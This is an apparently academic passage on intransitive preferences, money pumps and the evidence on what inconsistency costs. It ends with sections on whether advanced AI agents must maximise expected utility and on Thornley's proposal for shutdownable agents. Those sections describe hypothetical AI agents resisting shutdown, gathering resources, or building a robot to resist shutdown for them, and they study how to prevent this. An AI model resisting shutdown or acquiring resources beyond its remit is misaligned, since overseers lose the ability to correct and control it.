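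In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between imaginary college applicants. He estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each student ignored, and used the estimate to select the applicants. Among the 15 of 36 students who passed the screening, 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences with noise. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and one who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

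In the gambling experiment, Tversky found significant violations in five of the eight students, but his test used a standard distribution that doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities, such as "at least 50%". Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Few people noticed the correction, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited the original result as a demonstration that people violate transitivity or rational choice models.

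### The triangle inequality

Someone who switches between three rankings can produce a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a thesis adviser who is offered two of three meeting places at a time and always picks the nearer. She teaches beside a different one on each of three days, so she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, and does the same for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre.

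A stricter test is the *triangle inequality*, which requires, for any three options,

p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2.

This is the limit for anyone who switches between rankings. Applied to the opposite cycle, it also means the total can't be less than 1. The name comes from an equivalent form, p(x, z) ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z), which resembles the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined.

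The adviser's total is exactly 2, so she passes. Suppose another adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time. His total is 2.1, which no timetable could produce.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six violated the inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The student who chose e over a 85% of the time had a total of 2.15 for gambles a, c and e, which could easily be due to chance with only 20 choices per pair. One significant result among the 18 students who entered the screening is about what chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues also checked 107 sets of group data from other studies, and only four violated the inequality significantly. The clearest violations came from four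 of the 12 gray jays in an experiment by Thomas Waite.

They then ran a version with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for each pair of gambles in three sets. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another gave every gamble the same expected value, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student violated the inequality significantly, and did so in both cash sets.

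But a group can pass the test even if some of its members have cyclic preferences. Among the 100 people who faced A, B and C in the envelope experiment, 83 chose B over A, 67 chose C over B and 43 chose A over C. These proportions add up to 1.93, which satisfies the inequality even if all 18 people who cycled really had cyclic preferences, because the other 82 bring the average down.

The same thing can happen within one person who cycles only on some days. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violators, but they drew their simulated violators at random from all the probabilities that break the inequality. Someone who cycles only occasionally might not break it.

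### Separating errors from changes of mind

The triangle inequality has the opposite weakness as well. It allows for people who switch rankings, but not for people who make mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of someone who always prefers X to Y and Y to Z:

| Choice | Error rate | Probability in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 10% | X over Y: 0.9 |
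| Y or Z | 10% | Y over Z: 0.9 |
| Z or X | 30% | Z over X: 0.3 |
| Total | | 2.1 |

These are the second adviser's percentages. He may have had one fixed ranking all along and sometimes walked to the wrong building.

Birnbaum's *true-and-error models* allow for both possibilities. The experimenter asks each question twice in a session, mixed in with others, and assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within a session but can change between sessions. If the two answers differ, one must therefore be an error. With an error rate of e, they differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who gives different answers 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%.

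Repetition helps because an accidental cycle is unlikely to happen twice. The person in the table would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X 24% of the time, but would do it both times in only 6% of sessions. Someone with the same error rates who truly had those cyclic preferences would do it both times in 32% of sessions. The model uses the frequencies of all the answer patterns to estimate how often a person holds each possible set of preferences, including the two cycles.

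David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna provided a good test case in 2018. One of their triples had three equally likely payoffs for each gamble:

| Gamble | Payoffs | More likely to pay more than |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | Y (probability 2/3) |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | Z (probability 2/3) |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | X (probability 5/9) |

Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will cycle. Birnbaum reanalysed the answers of the 100 people in the experiment with a true-and-error model in 2020, and estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were the expected cycle and 18% were the opposite one. The evidence for cyclic preferences was significant in four of the 11 triples. Birnbaum agreed that Butler and Pogrebna had found real cycles, but their explanation covered only the less common kind. The opposite cycle would fit people who give extra weight to large differences,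 as regret theory supposes.

Group results like these can't show whether everyone cycles occasionally or a few people do it often. To find out, Birnbaum asked 22 people the same sort of questions 60 times each, over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. The other 15 made choices consistent with transitivity.

He also found that for 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. This is a problem for Regenwetter and colleagues, whose statistics treat each answer as an independent draw. The true-and-error model also makes a questionable assumption, that people don't change their minds during a session. If someone does, the model treats the change as an error. In simulations, though, the test for transitivity still gave the right answer when this happened.

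### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times, as in the experiment on the common-ratio effect, to get a test that works whatever form the noise takes. People make the most mistakes in close choices, and they also make those choices slowly. If a person's cyclic choices were mostly mistakes, some of them should therefore be slow.

Let p(x, y) be the share of trials in which a person picks x over y, let F(t) be the share of those x choices that took no longer than t, and let G(t) be the same share for the y choices. The data establish that the person likes x at least as much as y if

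p(x, y) × F(t) ≥ p(y, x) × G(t) at every time t.

If the left side is also strictly larger for some t, the person prefers x. The condition requires the person to have chosen x at least as often as y within every time limit. Someone who chooses x in 12 trials out of 20 does not meet it if they had chosen y five times and x twice by the end of the first second.

The argument assumes that on each trial the person feels a momentary preference, which is their true strength of preference v(x, y) plus noise that averages zero. They choose x if the result is positive and y if it is negative, and they choose faster when it is further from zero. A time limit therefore picks out momentary preferences above a certain strength. If the person chooses x more often than y within every time limit, then above any given strength, momentary preferences for x are at least as common as those for y. The average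 momentary preference, which is v(x, y), therefore can't favour y. The argument doesn't require the noise to be symmetric or the preferences to be transitive.

Two people from an experiment that Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues published in 2010 show how the method works. One chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the 32% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the 35% chance over the 29% chance in 60%. These majorities form a cycle, but the last choice fails the timing condition, so the case is inconclusive. The other person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. All three choices meet the timing condition, so under this method the cycle counts as real.

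Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the condition to the whole of that dataset and to another from Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues. They looked at every loop of gambles, such as A to B to C and back to A, and called it a *revealed cycle* if the timing condition established a preference at every step. The name is confusing, because most revealed cycles fit an ordinary ranking:

| Average across people | Davis-Stober data (60 people) | Kalenscher data (30 people) |
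|---|---|---|
| Loops that are revealed cycles | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Revealed cycles that violate transitivity | 19.2% | 13.8% |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4% of all loops in the first dataset and 7.5% in the second. The true number could be higher, since the method does not classify loops with an unclear step. People also differed widely. In the Kalenscher data, the share of revealed cycles that violated transitivity ranged from none to half.

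Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain these cases. That follows if the noise averages zero and response times depend on strength of preference in the way they assume. But in their main analysis, they also treat the observed frequencies as exact. Over 20 trials, someone indifferent between two gambles can easily choose one 12 times and the other 8, and someone indifferent among three will have cyclic majorities about a quarter of the time. The timing condition should remove many of these accidental cycles, but there is no reason to think it removes all of them.

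In the most frequent violations, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to where they started. The second person above did this. This cycle is the reverse of the one Tversky designed his gambles to produce, but it follows the same pattern as the cycle of the 16 people who chose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

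### How large the minority is

Researchers on both sides accept that most choices fit a transitive order. They disagree about a minority of patterns, and the size of that minority depends on the model. In the appendix to their paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe two other analyses of the 30 people in Kalenscher's study. In one, models that allow cycles best described seven of them. In the other, a version of Tversky's additive-difference model, which can produce cycles, fitted 14 of them well. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the variation, since studies of choices between gambles found that neither age nor alcohol had a large effect on violations of transitivity.

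The way an experimenter presents the options affects whether people's choices are transitive. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that used the statistical test recommended by Regenwetter and colleagues. People were much more likely to satisfy transitivity when the display made it easy to combine each option's attributes into an overall impression, though some still violated it. This fits Tversky's point about voters who hear speeches instead of debates.

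## What inconsistency costs, and when it pays

Nobody tried to exploit the people who chose in a cycle in these experiments, so they lost little or nothing by it. Cyclic preferences may do little harm even if they are irrational. Gustafsson's argument that they are irrational requires only that a dealer who exploits them could exist, but how much people lose depends on the dealers, shops and dangers they actually meet.

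Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices. Another 200 publications on regularity and related conditions didn't show people ending up worse off either. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases where inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers proposed ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look.

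As they acknowledge, the lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Many researchers seem to have assumed that the costs exist, and those who looked for them and found none may have struggled to publish.

### Trading against people who reverse their preferences

Preference reversals provide the most direct evidence of the cost of inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses gamble B over gamble A, but would ask £5 to sell A and only £3.50 to sell B. A dealer can sell them A for £5, swap it for B, and buy B back for £3.50, leaving them with no gamble and £1.50 less. This works only if the person will buy A at the price they named for selling it, which people are often reluctant to do.

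Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on reversals, but only four reported experiments that tested whether people lost money this way. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien found that trading against people cut the average loss per reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less common. The dealer's profit is the gap between the two prices, so people had presumably moved their prices closer together.

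In later experiments, inconsistency cost people money only briefly, because the reversals soon faded. Chu and Chu (1990) forced people to make the losing trades that their answers implied. In groups that faced at most two such trades, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, it fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. At £1.50 a trade, someone who learned after three trades would have lost £4.50.

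The lesson carried over to other decisions. Chu and Chu's participants also avoided losses on new pairs of bets. Cherry and colleagues found fewer reversals even in imaginary choices where the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly stopped reversing by lowering their prices for the long shots ($-bets) rather than changing their choices, which fits the earlier finding that most reversals come from overpricing these bets. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren found that just explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had a similar effect.

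Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that any of this has much bearing on everyday markets, where people don't lose money within minutes of reversing a preference. They argue that outside the laboratory people usually meet such blatant pumping only in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

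The evidence from markets without a dealer is mixed. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five rounds of an auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. But the auction may have lowered the prices of $-bets. The market price was the second-lowest asking price, so it was below what most people had asked. If people then moved their prices towards it, they would have lowered them most for $-bets, whose value is harder to judge. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had discovered what they really preferred. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect in their repeated markets, reversals did not become rarer.

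### An index based on shopping receipts

Economists can also look for inconsistency in what people buy. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example with two goods, which could be loaves and melons:

| Trip | Price of a loaf | Price of a melon | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 2 melons | $5 | $4 |
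| Second | $2 | $1 | 2 loaves, 1 melon | $5 | $4 |

On each trip, the shopper buys the $5 basket and passes up the $4 one, which they buy for $5 on the other trip. A dealer with some stock could sell the shopper the $5 basket each time and buy the $4 basket from the shop. After both trips, the dealer would have the same stock as before and an extra $2.

The *money-pump index* expresses this profit as a share of what the shopper spent, here $2 out of $10, or 20%. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define it for a cycle of n purchases as

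index = (the sum over k of pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁)) / (the sum over k of pₖ · xₖ),

where xₖ is the kth basket, pₖ · xₖ is its cost at the prices of the time, and the first basket follows the last. They count a cycle only if the shopper could have afforded the next basket at every step.

They applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern US city, grouped into four-week periods. Of these, 396 bought inconsistently at least once. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 out of an average monthly food bill of $213, and few households scored above 10%. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to score higher.

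Even 6% may be too high, because the data gave shelf prices and some shoppers had used coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated that price errors of about the size of the coupon discounts could account for all the violations, although they admit that their test is too lenient. When they simulated households that divided their budgets among the foods at random, only three or four of the 494 bought inconsistently, far fewer than in the real data. The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to how carelessly people shop.

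Nobody took the $12.80. Lanier and colleagues point out that the shopper in the table could have saved $2 by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. The $2 is a real loss only if the shopper would have been just as happy with that order. Suppose someone buys one of each good when both cost $1, and two of each during a festival, when both cost $2. A dealer would lose $2 on the first trip and make $4 on the second, but there is nothing odd about buying more for a festival. Echenique and colleagues' index excludes this case, because the shopper couldn't have bought the larger basket for the price of the smaller one.

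### Competition between dealers

People with inconsistent preferences may lose nothing if dealers compete for their business. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life. The mistake costs them nothing, because everyone pays the same market price for apples. But if they think that only one farmer's apples will work, that farmer can charge them a very high price.

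Laibson's main example is a woman who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, she gives each later day half the weight of the present one. She wrongly expects that tomorrow she will give equal weight to that day and the next. Her satisfaction with a day's food is the logarithm of the amount.

A dealer with no competitors offers to replace her food with 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units. By today's standards this is just as good, so she accepts. Tomorrow she wants more food immediately, and the dealer offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the last two days. She accepts again:

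| | Today | Tomorrow | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After trading with one dealer | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| After trading with competing dealers | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With one dealer, she ends up with less food every day. If dealers compete, she gets better terms. She first trades for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then trades back to what she started with, and loses nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that this holds generally in a competitive market, whatever people believe about their own future behaviour. Competition removes the whole loss in their model, so Gustafsson's reply that victims would still lose something to competing dealers doesn't apply. But the theorem requires that a person's satisfaction with one day's consumption not depend on what they consume on other days. Without this condition or some substitute for it, consumers whose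 tastes change are in general open to money pumps, according to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. The theorem also requires trading to be cheap. The 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* found that money pumps are plausible when there are transaction costs, but only when people mispredict their own behaviour.

Even a market with no money pumps can leave people worse off. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for three days, competitive trading gives her 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but she is worse off by her preferences on each of the three days, even if she predicts her later choices correctly. Today she would prefer the original allocation, but she can't stop herself from borrowing tomorrow against the last day's food.

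Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a similar problem with loans. Suppose borrowers slightly underestimate how much they will want to put off repaying. Lenders then offer contracts that look cheap to anyone who repays early but charge heavily for delay. Borrowers expect to repay early, so they borrow too much, and then they delay. Competition drives the lenders' profits to zero but doesn't stop them from offering these contracts.

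All these results concern preferences that change over time. They suggest that competition would also help someone with fixed but cyclic preferences among three gambles, but they don't prove it.

### How an inconsistent rule can do better

Glimcher argues that the brain uses energy to represent values precisely, so beyond some point, making choices more consistent takes more energy than it is worth. This is a defence of occasional mistakes, but other researchers have defended systematic violations of consistency as the best response to noise in people's judgements.

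In 2016 Andrew Howes and colleagues argued this for the attraction effect, in which a decoy makes people choose the option that dominates it. Suppose products have two features, each worth anything from £0 to £6 with equal probability. A shopper's estimates of these values are too noisy to use, but the shopper can see which product is better on each feature. If two products are each better on one feature, each has one feature worth £4 on average and another worth £2. Both products are therefore worth £6 on average, and the shopper has no reason to favour either.

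Now add a decoy that is worse than the target on both features but better than the competitor on the first. Among three products, the best, middle and worst values of a feature average £4.50, £3 and £1.50:

| Product | First feature | Second feature | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Best (£4.50) | Middle (£3.00) | £7.50 |
| Competitor | Worst (£1.50) | Best (£4.50) | £6.00 |
| Decoy | Middle (£3.00) | Worst (£1.50) | £4.50 |

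The shopper should now choose the target every time, which yields £7.50 on average. This breaks regularity, because adding the decoy raises the target's share from 50% to 100%. A shopper who obeyed regularity would have to keep choosing the target and the competitor equally often, and would get only £6.75 on average.

The decoy helps because its position is evidence about the other two products. If a shop or an experimenter chose that position deliberately, it is not evidence about them, and a shopper who follows the same rule is easy to manipulate.

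Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues made a related argument about cycles, also in 2016. They found that people comparing two streams of numbers give less weight to whichever number is lower at each moment. Suppose one stream is 7, 7, 4 and the other is 5, 5, 6. The totals are 18 and 16, but a person who ignores the lower number each time gets 14 and 6. The wider gap makes noise at the moment of decision less likely to reverse the choice.

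The rule sometimes picks the stream with the lower total. For example, it scores (9, 4, 4) at 9 and (5, 5, 5) at 10, although their totals are 17 and 15. It can also produce a cycle, favouring (2, 3, 1) over (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) over (2, 3, 1), and (1, 2, 3) over (3, 1, 2). Because all three streams have the same total, the cycle does no harm unless someone charges the chooser for each swap. If the noise is large enough, the rule's benefits outweigh its occasional mistakes.

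Animals can also gain from choosing in a cycle. Arkes and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer of an animal foraging in winter. The animal can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit per period, and starves if it runs out. Each patch yields either two units or nothing:

| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
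|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | None |
| Fair | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rich | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

With reserves between 15 and 38 units, the animal survives best by choosing Fair over Safe, Rich over Fair, and Safe over Rich. It chooses Rich over Fair because Rich offers more food for the same danger. The other two choices depend on the same two patches being available later. On the Safe patch, gains and losses balance on average, so a run of bad luck will eventually starve an animal that never leaves for another patch where it can rebuild its reserves.

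The Rich patch is so good for rebuilding reserves that the animal can wait until they are low before moving there. If storage were unlimited, an animal that moved there with 15 units and stayed would have about a 1 in 14 million chance of ever starving. On the Fair patch the chance would be about 5%, so an animal that has only Safe and Fair must start rebuilding its reserves much earlier. Any transitive set of choices would make the animal more likely to die.

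Arkes and colleagues conclude that an observer can't tell rational from irrational behaviour from transitivity alone, and must also know the animal's goals, reserves and surroundings. But the model doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rational, because the animal always prefers a higher chance of survival, and that preference is transitive. "Safe now, with Rich available later" is better than "Safe now, with Fair available later", so Gustafsson could treat them as different outcomes and accept the whole example.

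Two studies compared people's consistency with their success. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their probability estimates was not correlated with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In 2011 Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average, even after adjusting for their attitudes to risk. But expected utility doesn't require people to earn as much as possible. Someone who always takes the certain £4 of gamble C over gamble A can satisfy it and still earn less.

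## Whether advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility

People who choose inconsistently seldom lose much by it, because few dealers set out to exploit them. Some AI researchers think that advanced AI agents would rid themselves of inconsistency anyway. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Its usual form is:

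1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up following a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents act as if they maximise expected utility.

If this argument is right, people can predict something about machines that don't exist yet. Its proponents often add that such a machine would probably gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

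### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem proves the first premise, although writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links expected utility to four axioms, has nothing to do with dominated strategies. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. *Dutch book* arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest, since it shows that the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

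Money pumps could support the first premise instead, but they depend on assumptions that an opponent can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. An agent with a strict preference cycle can be exploited without that assumption, but ruling out cycles is much weaker than establishing expected utility. The money-pump case therefore depends mostly on the pump against incomplete preferences.

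Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky need to show that capable machines will in fact satisfy them.

### Preferential gaps

A machine that always chooses when given options may still have preferences that violate completeness. For example, it may have a preferential gap between an apple and an orange, so that it prefers neither, and a slight bruise on one doesn't make it prefer the other.

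*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. By this definition, a customer has a gap in their preferences if they choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

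The simplest money pump against an agent with preferential gaps uses two offers. Suppose the agent owns gamble A and has a gap between A and B, so that it prefers neither, even if A is made a penny worse. A dealer offers to swap A for B, then B for A minus a penny. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and lose a penny. But it can also refuse either offer without choosing anything it likes less.

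Thornley suggests that an agent can always avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B would then refuse to trade B for A minus a penny.

The rule never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and has foresight. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The rule forbids Y only if Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. But an agent with foresight would not have turned down X to reach a choice where every option was worse.

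Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which relies on a rule of precaution. An option is ruled out if it could lead, through rational choices, to something worse than anything the alternative could lead to. A simple version needs three offers:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a penny to end the offers | It has A minus a penny | It gets offer 2 |
| 2. Pay two pennies to end the offers | It has A minus two pennies | It gets offer 3 |
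| 3. Swap A for B | It has B | It keeps A for free |

At the third offer, the agent may take B or keep A. At the second offer, it may pay the two pennies, because refusing could leave it with B, which it doesn't prefer to A minus two pennies. So refusing the first offer could lead to A minus two pennies, which is worse than A minus one penny. The rule of precaution therefore requires the agent to pay the first penny, although it could have kept A for free.

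An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the money pump. Once it has turned down A minus a penny, it won't accept A minus two pennies, so refusing the first offer can lead only to A or B. But its choice at the second offer then depends on an option it can no longer have, and Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the assumption that only options still available matter.

Resolute agents with cyclic preferences rejected the same premise, but rejecting it is easier here because the agent never has to turn down something it prefers. Thornley adds that an engineer only needs to know whether developers can train agents to stick to a plan, and that it makes little difference whether doing so is irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

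### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argued in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences would have a reason to remove them. They compare such an agent to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one member wants apples and the other wants oranges. If a coin lands heads, the committee can trade one apple for three oranges, and if it lands tails, one orange for three apples. Once the coin has landed, one member will veto the trade. But before the toss, both would agree to accept whichever trade comes up, because each gains, on average, one of the fruit they want. Agreements like this set an exchange rate between apples and oranges, and enough of them would give the committee a single utility function.

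Sami Petersen replied the same year with a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, picks one of the rest and sticks to it. In the example, it would never plan to refuse both trades, so it doesn't waste the opportunity. It also needn't adopt a rate of exchange between apples and oranges. It could plan to accept both trades or only the one for oranges, because the second plan yields more oranges and fewer apples on average, and the agent has no preference between the two plans.

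Petersen's rule shows that an agent can keep some gaps in its preferences without following a dominated strategy. It is less clear how many gaps would remain after the agent had committed to many plans, since each one restricts what it can do later.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might not rule out any behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history.

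*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) discusses an apparent money pump. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have cyclic preferences, but it may have valued a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

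This is the same move as treating "x when the alternative is y" as a separate option. For people, Broome and Gustafsson limit the move by asking which differences it is rational to care about. That limit doesn't help predict a machine's behaviour, because its preferences may depend on differences that no sensible person would care about. Anyone using the argument therefore has to add a claim about what the machine's goals will be. They also need a claim about its beliefs, because sufficiently strange probabilities can also make any behaviour count as maximising expected utility.

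Bales suggests two possible sources of such claims. AI systems may tend towards simple utility functions, or current training methods may give some idea of what goals later systems will have. A system whose goals cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy, such as winning as many games of chess as possible, would probably seek resources and try to survive. But that prediction depends mostly on the assumption about goals. Bales himself wonders whether we would learn more from knowing the goals than from the expected-utility model.

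### Pressure towards consistency

Bales also rejects the rest of the argument, at least in its strong form. He notes that Gustafsson's argument for continuity isn't a true money pump, because the agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss. An AI that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might be right to pay a fixed sum to avoid even a tiny chance of it.

He also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Machines may encounter dealers who could run a money pump as rarely as people do. Consistency doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so its developers might do better to teach it about finance.

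Consistency also has disadvantages. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than is feasible. An AI with cyclic preferences might also have reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its successor has the same preferences except that it prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to be worse off.

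Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. He is also less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money-pump argument for it succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI will behave.

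Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, similarly claims that because money pumps make agents with cyclic preferences poorer, competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. This pressure works against cycles that somebody exploits. It is much weaker on an agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's rule, because that agent never pays for what it could have had for free.

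### An agent that doesn't care when it is shut down

Thornley wants developers to create preferential gaps on purpose, to solve the *shutdown problem* of building a useful agent that won't stop people from switching it off. Two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, suggest that the problem is hard to solve if the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, it will prefer whichever gets slightly better. It may then resist shutdown to get the long life, or try to get itself shut down to get the short one.

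A gap doesn't have this problem. Thornley calls each possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a *trajectory*. He proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent might always choose five paperclips over three if shutdown comes at the same time either way. But it would choose at random between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips each contained.

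Outside training, an agent can't be sure when shutdown will come, so its actions are gambles over trajectories. In one of Thornley's examples, resisting shutdown costs a paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
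| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whichever of the two shutdown times occurs.

Thornley proves this from several conditions. He first extends POST to gambles, so that the agent has a preference between two gambles only if they give some chance to exactly the same lengths of life. He then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference among. For example, a customer with no preference among five flavours of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of being shut down at one time instead of another,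 which Thornley calls *neutrality*. It also follows that the agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it would be better for at least one length of life and no worse for any other.

With a few more conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, the agent always picks the gamble X with the highest value of

the sum over all lengths l of u(X given l),

where u(X given l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length l. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent leaves the probabilities out, and so behaves as if it couldn't affect them.

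The result depends on several assumptions about real agents, including that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of life, and that resisting shutdown almost always uses resources the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley gives some exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, just because that was the most convenient place. Or, before a coin toss, it might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads.

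An agent like this would be a counterexample to the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Its preferences have gaps only between gambles it never has to choose between in practice, so they are complete over its actual options, but they violate independence. Suppose gambles X and Y both give one paperclip if shutdown is early. Late shutdown has a 20% chance under X and an 80% chance under Y. If shutdown is late, X gives six paperclips and Y gives five, so the agent prefers X. Now mix each, half and half, with a gamble that guarantees late shutdown and one paperclip. Given late shutdown, the mixture with X averages about 1.8 paperclips and the mixture with Y about 2.8, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

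Thornley admits that money pumps for independence might give the agent a reason to change its preferences. He thinks this would be difficult and take considerable resources, and that people would probably notice, because the agent wouldn't spend extra resources to hide the change.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose giving up continuity as well. Their agent gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over its other tasks, so no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying. Such an agent would be hard to exploit, for the reason Bales gives. But unless something limits the priority, the agent would also abandon any task for the tiniest increase in the chance of obeying. Benavoli and colleagues need incompleteness for a different purpose. If developers force people to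 choose between answers they can't compare, the people may choose differently next time, and an AI learning from their choices will take them to be irrational.

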